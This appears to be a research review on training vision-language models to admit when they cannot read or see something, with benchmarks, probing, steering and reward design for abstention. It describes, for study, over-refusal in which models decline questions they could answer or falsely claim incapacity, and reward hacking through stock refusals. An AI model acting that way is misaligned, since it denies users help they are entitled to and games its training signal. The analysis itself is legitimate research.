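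Rep2Act learns from labelled examples instead of a reward. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a reward to train models on text problems with a missing premise. Plain GRPO raised the abstention rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 21.1% to 63.6%. The model's written reasoning identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so on at least 14% of the problems it identified the gap but the model still answered. Gu and colleagues then trained models to declare, before solving a problem, whether it was answerable, and rewarded them for acting in line with the declaration. These models abstained in nearly every case where they had identified a gap.

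That reward would not help with small print because, like the Abstain-R1 reward, it scores abstaining lower than a wrong answer on problems that have a solution.

### Impossible wording and missing sights

How easily a model notices a gap depends on where the gap is. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos with questions. In each pair, one version has a definite answer and the other doesn't. In the unanswerable versions, either a wall hides the event, the video stops before the outcome is settled (for example, while dice are still tumbling), or the video is complete but the question about it is impossible to answer.

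The table shows how often four of the 16 models abstained on the unanswerable versions when the prompt didn't mention abstaining.

| Model | Wall hides the event | Impossible question, same scenes | Video stops early | Impossible question, same scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 17.0% | 6.5% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 16.6% | 24.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 23.7% | 28.6% | 0.4% | 23.8% |
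| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 14.1% | 33.8% | 12.9% | 82.3% |

The median model noticed impossible questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence. Most of that difference came from the scenes in which the video stops early. The impossible questions for those scenes contain a false premise that a model can detect from the text alone, such as that a colour has a weight. The questions for the wall scenes ask about details that the video can't show, and models noticed these only slightly more often than they noticed the wall. A question like "What dose is printed on this packet?" has no false premise either, so small print belongs with the gaps that models notice least.

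The main score in TRAPSBench penalises models that abstain on everything. It multiplies accuracy on the answerable versions by the difference between correct and false abstention:

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstention} - \text{false abstention})$$

The best score without a hint was 0.292 out of 1. With a hint to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct abstentions rose from 30% to 83%, while its false ones rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. As on VAD-R, the model could already tell sufficient from insufficient evidence in many cases without the hint.

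Probes on Qwen3-VL-8B support this. Pramono and colleagues trained them on one kind of scene and tested them on another, because a probe tested only on scenes with walls might just detect walls. Probes trained on wall scenes correctly ranked about 76% of pairs of complete and early-stopped videos. The figure was almost the same on videos for which the model had invented an outcome. They report each probe at its best layer, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had chosen the layer in advance.

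### More reasoning can mean fewer refusals

Whether step-by-step reasoning helps turn a weak internal signal into an admission depends on the model. On TRAPSBench, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention by 4–13 points, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did worse than the ordinary version. In about 24% of the cases where the reasoning version invented an outcome, its written reasoning contained expressions of doubt, but it answered anyway.

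*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in models that plan actions for robots. It paired 1,250 images with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on only 39.0%. Raising the reasoning level within the GPT-5.4 family lowered abstention. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra deliberation helps a model come up with a plausible plan or workaround.

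Their reasons for abstaining, unlike those Wu and colleagues listed for household robots, include a category for missing capabilities. They assume a robot with only a camera and a gripper, so answering "Does the orange smell bad?" requires a sense it lacks. A person in the room could answer, so a refusal here is an incapacity refusal. In 188 of GPT-5.4's failures, the model instead proposed a physical test, such as squeezing or lifting an object, to find out something the robot could not sense.

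A prompt that presented abstaining as acceptable raised GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3%. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a robot that abstained every time would score 100%. The missing capabilities are also whole senses, so a model can learn that it lacks them from a description of the robot, much as it can check a list of its tools. It has no similar list to check when print may be too small for it to read.

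### Two ways to answer without seeing

A model might answer without evidence because it ignores the picture, or because it behaves internally as though it had seen something that isn't there. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) calls the first failure a textual bias and the second a spurious image, and argues that the mirages Asadi and colleagues described mix the two. With the medicine label, a textual bias would be answering "50 mg" because that is the usual dose. A spurious image would be something more like an internal picture of a label that reads "50 mg".

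The difference matters for rewards because a model that ignored the photo may still encode that its dose came from the wording. A model that has built a false picture may contain much less information marking the dose as unseen. Balancing the training questions so that their wording no longer predicts the answer would also help only against textual biases.

To find the failures in responses to real images, Ben-Levi and colleagues compared what each model wrote with and without the image. If it gave the same answer in much the same words, they counted the response as a mirage. If it said it couldn't answer without the image, they counted its response with the image as genuine. They paired mirages with genuine responses to paraphrases of the same question about the same image.

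Linear probes on two open models identified the mirages with 57–75% accuracy, depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier given only the response text reached 45–67%. Probes given the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 71–97%. But the labels depend on how similar the responses with and without the image are, and the activations come from those same responses, so these probes may partly have learned the labelling rule.

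The evidence for two separate failures is indirect. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans whose wording reveals little about the answers. For the smaller model, the correct answer on VQA-RAD was about a third less probable after the question than after an uninformative prompt, while on MMMU-Pro it was about 3.3 times as probable. Textual biases therefore explain mirages on MMMU-Pro much better than on VQA-RAD, where the model may be making up image content. Ben-Levi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they didn't test it by changing the activations.

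They also found no mirage signal in the vision encoder or in the layers that connect it to the language model. This is unsurprising if the problem lies in how the model uses the image to answer a question. The finding also suggests that developers looking for a signal of unreadable print should start in the later layers.

### When the signal is missing

In one case, a model seems to have almost none of the information it needs to answer correctly. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered indoor scenes from angles that make one object look larger than another when it is really the same size or smaller. Eight models followed the misleading appearance in 36% to 68% of their answers about size. Probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B could easily recover which object looked larger, but were close to chance on which one actually was larger.

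A reward can't make the model report the true size from those activations, but it may still teach the model to abstain when the view is unreliable. After fine-tuning on unreliable views, the same model almost never answered according to the misleading appearance. It abstained on 86.2% of these questions and got the other 13.8% right. A model can therefore learn to decline without being able to work out the answer, perhaps by recognising the camera angle. Similarly, it could decline to state a dose in small print just by detecting that the characters are too small for it to read.

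When an object partly or fully hid another, no model scored above 55% both on questions it could answer and on questions where it should have replied "cannot determine". Gemini 3.0 Flash came closest, with 63.3% on the first kind and 51.4% on the second. GPT-5-mini scored 66.2% and 8.4%. Zhang and colleagues also found that models do less by default than they can do when asked. GPT-5.4 picked the most informative of five views 70.9% of the time when told to choose one. When it had to either answer correctly or abstain and then pick that view, it succeeded 28.5% of the time.

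Training models to decline also seems to work less well where the signal is weak. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten base models not to answer when the image doesn't support an answer. It reports that the remaining failures were concentrated where valid and wrong images were hard to tell apart.

### Offering "unknown" on a ruined image

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether an object was in a photo, allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". They then damaged the photo. The table shows how often three of the models chose "unknown", followed by their accuracy on the ordinary yes/no version with heavy noise, where guessing gives about 50%.

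| Model | Normal photo: "unknown" | 75% blacked out: "unknown" | Heavy noise: "unknown" | No image: "unknown" | Heavy noise: accuracy on yes/no version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 9% | 78% | 0% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 5% | 81% | 0% | 60% |
| Molmo-7B | 1% | 2% | 16% | 0% | 75% |

The other four models chose "unknown" at most 3% of the time on any damaged photo. Gemma and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it more often on noisy photos, but never when the image was missing altogether, even though a missing image is a much more obvious gap.

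The accuracy figures hint that a model's caution may depend on its own ability to see rather than on the state of the photo. All seven models received equally noisy photos, and the two that chose "unknown" most often, Gemma and Qwen3-VL-32B, also coped worst with the noise. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because Qwen3-VL-4B was the next worst, with 65% accuracy, and chose "unknown" only 3% of the time. Seven models are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

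### Steering a model towards abstention

Developers can also use an internal signal without retraining the model by steering its activations, as Itai and colleagues did. Pramono and colleagues derived a steering direction from answerable and unanswerable videos. Adding it in one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54% when the prompt permitted "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. Two other model families were less sensitive to the prompt.

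This shows that the direction affects abstention, but refusing more often on answerable videos is not an improvement. A useful method has to steer the model only where evidence is missing. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features linked to abstaining and to answering, then pushed the model towards abstention more strongly when the abstention features were already active.

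On UNK-VQA, the method raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's correct abstentions from 33.2% to 50.3%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. A prompt encouraging abstention produced 93.8% correct abstentions but only 6.1% accuracy. Steering with an ordinary direction, without the sparse features, did almost as well as the full method on the combined score (38.2 against 38.7).

The benefit depended on why the question was unanswerable. Hasanov and colleagues measured how often the model both answered a solvable question and declined its unsolvable counterpart. When the question didn't fit the image, this rate rose from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method they tried. When the correct option was missing from the list, it rose from 24.6% to 30.2%, but rejecting low-confidence answers reached 41.3%. The features came from examples in which the question mostly didn't fit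 the image, so a developer who wants to steer a model towards admitting that it can't read small print would probably need features from examples with small print.

### Print that a person could read

Almost all of this evidence concerns gaps that would stop any observer, such as a wall that hides the collision or a video that ends before the dice land. VAD-R comes closest to the case of small print, since 52% of its unanswerable questions are labelled as involving a target that is too small or too low in resolution. But the label means that no viewer could answer reliably, and the judgement prompt refers to "a viewer" rather than the model.

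Suppose a person can read print down to 8 pixels high in a photo, while a model needs at least 14. VAD-R tests whether the model recognises that 5-pixel print is unreadable. Incapacity concerns print between 8 and 14 pixels, which a person can read but the model can't. VAD-R would label that print as answerable, and Rep2Act would then train the model to choose A and give a dose. A few such cases may be among the unanswerable questions, because a model did most of the checking, but the human check suggests that there aren't many.

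There are reasons to expect some signal in that range. Print too small to read usually still shows up in the image, for example as a row of grey marks where the dose should be. A person can similarly see that a distant sign has writing on it without being able to read it. Whitehead and colleagues' selector also picked up some signal of a model's mistakes on ordinary photos, though its many unnecessary abstentions suggest that the signal is far from precise.

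The encoder may weaken the evidence that print is there, as well as the print itself. Lan and colleagues found that an encoder's representations of different parts of an image became more alike in its deeper layers. If the representation of the area with the dose ends up much like that of the blank cardboard around it, the model may have no sign that it missed anything.

To test this directly, researchers could photograph labels at many print sizes and find the smallest size that people can read reliably and the smallest that each model can. They could then train a probe on each model's correct and incorrect readings of the labels that people can read. If the probe still predicts which labels the model will misread when all the print is the same height, it is detecting more than small print. Researchers could also compare two models with different encoders. If one needs print 14 pixels high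 and the other needs 10, only the first model's probe should mark 12-pixel print as unreadable.

None of these studies uses sound, where the limit can be easier to establish. Many speech models take audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which can't carry pitches above 8,000 hertz. If a recording contains an alarm at 12,000 hertz, a person may hear it clearly, but the model receives none of it. No reward could teach the model to detect that alarm, because its input is the same with or without it. The model could learn only that it can't detect pitches that high, and say so whenever a user asks about one.

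## Does rewarding refusal teach recognition or only refusing?

A model may have an internal signal that print is unreadable and still not learn to use it, because it can answer "I can't make out the print" for any photo of a label and avoid the penalty for a wrong dose. When the label is unreadable, a model that detects this and a model that refuses every label give the same answer and earn the same reward. Their rewards differ only on readable labels, where the model that always refuses misses the points for a correct answer.

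### Teaching refusal on MoHoBench

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* compares four ways of training vision-language models to refuse. The researchers trained three small open models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 other questions from MoHoBench, all unanswerable from the image. About a third call for a subjective or philosophical judgement. The rest depend on context outside the image, contain a false assumption or describe their target too vaguely.

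A judge model, Qwen3.5, gave each response one of four labels:

- An attempted answer commits to an answer, even a hedged one.
- An evidence-based refusal blames the image or the question, for example because the image shows too little.
- A safety-based refusal treats the request as harmful.
- A generic refusal gives no clear reason.

The judge also flagged mixed responses, which contain both refusal wording and a real attempt to answer, such as "The image doesn't show the dose, but it is 50 mg."

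Besides supervised fine-tuning, the researchers tried DPO (direct preference optimisation) and SimPO, which both learn from preference pairs, and ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with preference learning. The table shows the results for prompts with no mention of refusing. "Refused" covers all three kinds of refusal.

| Training | InternVL3-2B: refused | Mixed | InternVL3-8B: refused | Mixed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: refused | Mixed |
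|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 1.8% | 26.6% | 1.6% | 34.7% | 2.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% | 27.9% | 90.3% | 17.1% | 94.9% | 17.7% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 2.1% | 31.1% | 1.0% | 88.7% | 24.1% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 33.2% | 87.3% | 13.4% | 94.2% | 22.3% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 2.8% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 38.9% | 2.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO made all three models refuse most questions, but up to a third of the responses also tried to answer. With ORPO, as few as 51% of InternVL3-2B's responses may have been clean refusals. Some mixed responses may be harmless, since the flag would also catch "I can't read the print, but this medicine usually comes as 50 mg." Still, a model that had recognised that the image didn't show the answer would have little reason to give one.

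The share of InternVL3-2B's refusals labeled evidence-based also rose, from 62% before training to 100% (all 789) after supervised fine-tuning. This may not show recognition, because the label depends on the reason the response states. Every question in the test lacks an answer in the image, so a model could probably earn the label with one stock sentence about insufficient evidence.

Experiments with the untrained models also suggest that refusal depends on much more than what the image shows. An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised InternVL3-2B's refusals by 27 percentage points, while a vaguer instruction to refuse requests that "should not be answered" raised them by 41 points. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model refused 14–24% of the questions, depending on the model and the instruction.

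The researchers also steered the models with a direction computed from questions the models had naturally refused or answered, which raised refusals by 1–15 points. Only 43–82% of the responses that switched from answering to refusing gave an evidence-based reason, so the direction seems to reflect both a general tendency to refuse and something about evidence.

### What the controls can't rule out

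To check whether the trained models had started to refuse everything, the researchers asked each one to explain what was in the 176 test images. None of the 12 trained versions refused any of these requests. The researchers also tested the models on 650 questions from MMMU, a test of academic subjects with images, and found no detectable change in accuracy. The differences ranged from −2.15 to +0.92 points, and every confidence interval included zero.

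These controls rule out a model that refuses every request with an image, but not one that refuses difficult, answerable questions. "Explain what is in the image" always has an easy answer and doesn't resemble the pointed questions in the training data. A model could learn to describe images on request, refuse most questions about specific details, and still pass this control perfectly.

MMMU is harder, with the untrained models getting only 45–54% of the questions right, but accuracy is a poor way to detect unnecessary caution. If training makes a model refuse questions that it would have got wrong, its accuracy stays the same, even if it could have answered some of them correctly with a little more effort. The measurements also don't rule out a real drop in accuracy, since the confidence interval for the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B after supervised fine-tuning runs from −4.8 to +0.5 points.

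MoHoBench acknowledges that it has no matched answerable questions. For the medicine label, these would ask the same question about photos of similar packaging where the model can read the dose. A model that refuses 95% of the unreadable labels and 5% of the readable ones has learned something about telling whether print is readable. A model that refuses 95% of both has learned only to refuse, but MoHoBench would give the two models the same score.

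### When every answer in the group is a refusal

Reinforcement learning gives a model a way to correct unnecessary refusals, because a correct answer earns more than abstaining. But the model has to try an answer before it can be rewarded for one. Under the ternary reward, a GRPO group of eight refusals has eight rewards of 0. The average is 0, the standard deviation is 0, and each refusal's advantage is

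$$A_i = \frac{0 - 0}{0 + \epsilon} = 0$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that developers add to avoid dividing by zero. The update multiplies each answer's advantage by the change that would make the answer more likely, so the whole group contributes nothing. Changing the value of a refusal from 0 to −0.5 or +0.5 makes no difference, since all eight rewards would still be equal. The bonus that Pan and colleagues give for refusing hard questions can't help either, because it depends on the share of attempts that succeed and this group has no attempts.

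If the model attempts the question with probability $P$ each time, a group of eight contains only refusals with probability $(1-P)^8$:

| Chance of attempting an answer | Groups with only refusals |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% |

Groups with equal rewards are common in ordinary training too. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same loss of signal when a model gets every attempt right or every attempt wrong. In one run on competition mathematics, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that 59% of training steps included groups with no variation in reward. These groups waste computation, but the model still attempts each problem and may succeed later. If a model has stopped attempting a question, training provides no evidence that the model could now answer it.

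*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this state the abstention trap and describes how models get into it. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and refusals but no correct answers. Any reward that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer then gives the refusals positive advantages, so the model learns to abstain before it has had much chance to learn what it can answer.

Their alternative makes the reward for an answer depend on the other answers in its group. If at least one answer in the group is correct, correct answers get +1, and wrong answers and refusals both get −1. If none is correct, refusals get +1 and wrong answers −1. In the first stage of training, they score answers to some questions with an ordinary accuracy reward, which gives no advantage to refusals in a group without correct answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, the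 factual questions used in training, and on ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice science questions that the model didn't train on. R-Tuning is an older supervised method that replaces the answers to uncertain questions with "I don't know".

| Method | NaturalQuestions: correct | Abstained | ARC-Challenge: correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 81.7% | 0.3% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 10.3% | 87.8% |
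| Accuracy reward | 56.3% | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 71.9% | 18.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 80.0% | 9.1% |

The accuracy reward raised correct answers on NaturalQuestions to 56.3%, so the model could learn to answer many of the questions it got wrong before training. With the ternary reward, it gave fewer correct answers than before training. But wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, and the model still answered almost half of the questions. Gao and colleagues say that ternary rewards often lead models to abstain on every question, so this run shows a milder version of the problem.

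KARL's rule would be risky for small print, because it treats one correct answer as proof that the question is solvable. Suppose a group contains four honest admissions and four blind guesses, each with a 20% chance of matching the dose. At least one guess will be right in 59% of such groups, and the honest admissions in those groups will earn −1.

### The collapse law

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why a model can stop answering even when the reward clearly favours answering some questions. Let $q$ be the chance that its answer to a question is right. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for wrong answers, a model that attempts the question with probability $P$ has an expected score of $P\,[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda]$. Training doesn't adjust $P$ directly. It adjusts an underlying number $v$, where $P = 1/(1+e^{-v})$,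 and the push on $v$ is

$$P(1-P)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

The last part is the KL penalty, which should pull the model back towards its original behaviour. Here $\beta$ is the penalty's strength and $v_0$ is the original value of $v$. But the factor $P(1-P)$ multiplies both the penalty and the reward, and is close to zero when the model almost never answers. With $\lambda = 4.5$ and a question the model would get right 90% of the time, the reward's push towards answering is 0.11 when $P$ is 50% and 0.00045 when $P$ is 0.1%.

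This explains why a model stays silent, but not why it would stop answering a question that it usually gets right. Che and colleagues' result requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the models they analyse:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decision to answer depends on a shared internal signal with a limited range, so learning to decline hard questions also makes the model decline easy ones.
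- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

In one of their simulations, a model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With $\lambda = 4.5$, answering everything scores about −1.5 per question, abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the easier half scores about +0.2. With a strong signal of which questions are easy, the best policy scores close to +0.2 by answering 47% of all questions. The trained model answered none. With $\lambda = 1$, answering everything scores +0.1, and the model didn't collapse into abstaining on everything.

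A developer could easily mistake the collapse for progress, because the average training reward rises steadily from a negative number towards zero while the model answers fewer and fewer questions. The remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the training time. Plotting the share of questions answered alongside the reward would reveal the problem.

GRPO introduces a further distortion when answers become rare. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one wrong answer and seven refusals. The average reward is $-\lambda/8$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{7}/8$, so the wrong answer's advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, whatever the value of $\lambda$. A lone correct answer gets +2.65. Over many such groups, training therefore favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, even if the developer chose $\lambda = 4.5$ to set the threshold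 at 82%. The threshold formula for GRPO groups given earlier holds within a group that contains many answers, but not over many groups with at most one answer each.

Some developers discard groups in which every response gets the same reward and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that the collapse then takes fewer training steps but the same number of sampled responses, because the discarded groups contributed nothing.

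### Silent on questions it could answer

Che and colleagues then trained real models on a mix of factual questions that the models usually got right and questions that they usually got wrong. The first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. For this test, they used a method that is related to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

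On 500 held-out questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so training had made it refuse questions it could answer correctly.

The researchers repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%. So learning to refuse the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. All three pairs of runs gave the same result. In a single run, the 7B version also stopped answering within ten steps, and about 6,000 steps passed before its median recovered to 100%. But its average probability of answering reached only 65%, so it had not resumed answering many of the questions.

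This is strong evidence that a reward can teach refusing without recognition, but the researchers built the mixture to meet their first condition. Each refusal was also a single token, and a model that writes refusals in its own words may behave differently. The same conditions seem plausible for images. If most of the labels in a training set are unreadable and the penalty is high, answering every question loses points. If the model also relies on one rough signal of difficulty for all labels, it could learn to refuse large print as well as small print.

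### Keeping refusals out of training

Che and colleagues' repair is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence separately. The developer then hides answers below a chosen confidence when people use the model. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a stated confidence $c$, the reward is

$$R = \alpha a + 1 - (a - c)^2$$

This reward adds a bonus of $\alpha$ for correctness to the Brier score. If the model is right with probability $q$ and reports that as its confidence, its expected reward is $1 + (\alpha - 1)q + q^2$. With $\alpha = 0$, a model that is right 30% of the time could increase its reward by becoming less accurate and lowering its confidence to match. With any $\alpha$ above 1, greater accuracy always increases the expected reward. Damani and colleagues' reward corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ apart from a constant, and at that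 value the incentive to improve disappears when the model is never right.

The model cannot refuse, and it keeps getting evidence about every question. With $\alpha = 2$, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-1.5B was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended at 98% and 94% respectively. The researchers read the confidence from the model's activations with a simple probe, so they haven't shown that a model would learn to state it in words.

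In the medicine label example, a model trained with this repair always produces a dose, so it gets no practice in saying that the print is too small. Developers who want that explanation would have to teach it separately, and could again end up rewarding the model for giving it even when the model hasn't recognized that the print is too small.

### Why ternary rewards have often worked

Several groups have used ternary rewards without making their models refuse everything, and Che and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't contradict their result. Those groups used a penalty of 1, so GRPO's distortion, which replaces every penalty with 1, had no effect. Their training questions may also have been easy enough that a model gained points by answering all of them.

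Wei and colleagues' results mostly fit this explanation. With retrieved documents, their Llama model was right slightly more often than wrong on CRAG before training, and training raised its accuracy. Without documents, their Qwen model gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as right ones before training and abstained on about 68% of questions afterward. Much of that abstention was justified because the model could answer so few questions correctly. These figures are test scores, so they indicate only roughly whether the training questions met the condition.

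Before training, a developer can check for this condition by making the model answer every question and computing its average score under the planned penalty. If the score is negative, they can add questions that the model can answer or start with a lower penalty. This doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to recognise unreadable print, but it removes one of the conditions for the collapse.

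### Paying for refusals whatever the image shows

In Che and colleagues' experiments, training went wrong even though the reward ranked the possible responses correctly. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* instead studies flawed rewards. The refusals it examines concern safety rather than perception, but the same problem would arise if a developer rewarded "I can't see that" without checking the image.

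The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse requests that came with an image. Each training example had a risk label. The simplest reward used this label and a search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unable to", but had no access to the image:

| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
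| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, which applied to every response, refusing an ambiguous request earned 1.5 points more than answering it, whatever the image showed. A model therefore could not earn more by using the image to decide whether that request was acceptable.

A much larger model then judged how often the trained models had hacked the reward, for instance with an unnecessary or stock refusal. The table compares the simplest reward with two others on test requests that were clearly harmless or clearly risky. One adds credit for using words from a reference answer and deducts 0.1 points for refusing an ambiguous request. The other also rewards mentioning things that appear in the image, checked by keyword matching.

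| Model size | Risk label only | With reference answer | With image keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but under the simplest reward even the 32B model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. When the researchers added ambiguous requests to both training and testing, hacking under that reward rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4B model. Because the test requests changed too, we can't attribute the whole rise to what the models learned. The models in the table never trained on ambiguous requests, so the reward for refusing such requests can't explain the hacking reported there.

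Rewarding image keywords made the results worse at every size. A model can earn this reward by naming visible objects without using them to decide anything. For a medicine label, "I can see a white box with a blue stripe, but I can't make out the dose" would sound more careful than a bare refusal but could be just as false. In a separate experiment on charts, a large vision-language model checked whether the image supported the response, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. However, refusals skipped this check and got a neutral score, so the check couldn't favour a refusal based on the image over a stock one.

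The researchers also tried an extreme reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal and at most +1 for anything else. Between 45% and 68% of the trained models' responses counted as hacking, depending on model size and training method. A grader that accepts one stock sentence as a full admission of incapacity creates a milder version of the same incentive.

### False incapacity claims

A model that has learned to refuse without learning to recognize what it can't do will deny abilities it has. GPT-4V declined questions in MM-SAP that it could answer, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 rejected most of the answerable questions in VAD-R. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the Llama model answered 81.7% of ARC-Challenge correctly without R-Tuning and abstained on 87.8% with it. Those shares add up to 169.5%, so the tuned model must have declined at least 69.5% of the questions after the original had answered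 them correctly. R-Tuning may have damaged some of that knowledge, but it is hard to believe that it destroyed most of it.

Most of these cases concern missing knowledge or evidence. A false "I can't perceive that" may be harder for a user to challenge, because the user can see the label but not what the encoder passes on. A blind user may be unable to check either. If the model answers that the print is too small when it could have read it, the user may take several unnecessary close-ups or stop using the model for labels.

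Whether such a claim is dishonest depends on its cause. A model that says it can't see the label when it is following a rule about medication misrepresents its reasoning, which counts as deception under OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. A model that underestimates its ability to see doesn't clearly fit that definition, although it misleads the user just as much. The card's main tests of honesty about failure detect models that claim too much, so a model that denied every ability would do well on all of them.

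A developer can detect these claims by pairing each unanswerable item with a similar answerable one. For example, the developer could photograph each packet from two distances, chosen so that a person can read both photos but the model can read only the closer one. The developer would then measure how much more often the model says "the print is too small" about the distant photo than about the closer one. The set should also include some distant photos that the model can read because the print is bold. Otherwise the model could pass by refusing whenever the packet looks small.

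Developers can also make the model give a dose after it refuses, as Che and colleagues did with factual questions. Some of these forced answers will be lucky guesses. Let $f$ be the share of forced answers that are right and $b$ the share that are right when the photo is missing. If the model always reads correctly when it can see the print and otherwise guesses, the share of refusals that were false is

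$$x = \frac{f - b}{1 - b}$$

With four equally common doses, $b$ is 25%. If the model gets 40% of the forced answers right, about 20% of its refusals were false. If it gets 95% right, about 93% were.

When a developer tests a refusal by forcing an answer, the answer must come from the same model with the same tools and amount of reasoning. GPT-5.4, for example, could count the w's in "waspbewwy" only with reasoning on. If the developer allows more reasoning in the test than the model had when it refused, they will count some honest admissions as false.

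## A worked reward scheme for questions about images

To reward "the print is too small for me" only when it is true, a developer needs to know why the model fails on each photo. They also need training photos that don't give the reason away, and a reward that favours accurate reasons without making refusal too attractive. The illustrative scheme below tries to do this for the medicine label, but it has not been tested as a whole. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but the parts may not work together, and the reward values are only examples.

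### Labelling a failure by what fixes it

Suppose the user asks, "Is the dose on this packet above the usual maximum?" The model has to read the dose and recall the maximum, so a wrong answer could come from either step. The developer can find out which step failed by changing one thing at a time and asking again.

| Test | Result | Ground of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Show people the same photo | They can't read the dose | Missing evidence |
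| Give the model a correct description of the label | It now answers correctly | Perception |
| Enlarge the part of the photo with the dose | It now answers correctly | Perception, because the print is too small |
| Tell the model the usual maximum | It now answers correctly | Knowledge |

A model that needs both the description and the maximum to answer correctly lacks both. If it still fails when given both, its reasoning is at fault.

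The closest precedent is a study by Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, which used questions such as which country the building in a photo is in. They first asked the model whether the building was, say, Mukden Palace, then repeated the question with three wrong names. The model counted as recognising the building only if it accepted the correct name and rejected the other three. If it recognised the building but got the country wrong, they asked for the country again with the building's name in the question.

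On PopVQA, a set of questions about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings, four open models failed to recognise the subject in 9–23% of cases. In about 37%, they recognised it but got the fact wrong even when the question named the subject. In another 14–21%, they recognised the subject but gave the right answer only when the question named it, so they could recall the fact but didn't connect it to the subject in the image.

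Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model answered, and applied the matching fix. Accuracy rose by 31–39 percentage points. GPT-5 supplied the missing names and facts, so much of the gain reflects what GPT-5 knows. The probes scored 97 at distinguishing degraded photos from unfamiliar subjects, on a measure where random guessing scores 31, but the researchers had degraded the photos artificially. The probes scored only 53.5, against 49.8 for guessing, at distinguishing facts the model lacked from facts it could recall when given the name. Vo and colleagues treat their labels as practical diagnoses, not proof of what caused each error.

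### What a description can and can't show

The description test is useless for "What dose is printed on this packet?", because a correct description contains the answer. It works for the question about the maximum, where the model still has to work out the answer after reading. The developer should supply the description. In Vision-SR1, by contrast, Li and colleagues tested whether the model's own description was enough to answer from. Whoever writes the developer's description shouldn't see the question, because they may include the conclusion. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar precaution with visual puzzles, describing each image in isolation so that the text can't hint at the pattern connecting them.

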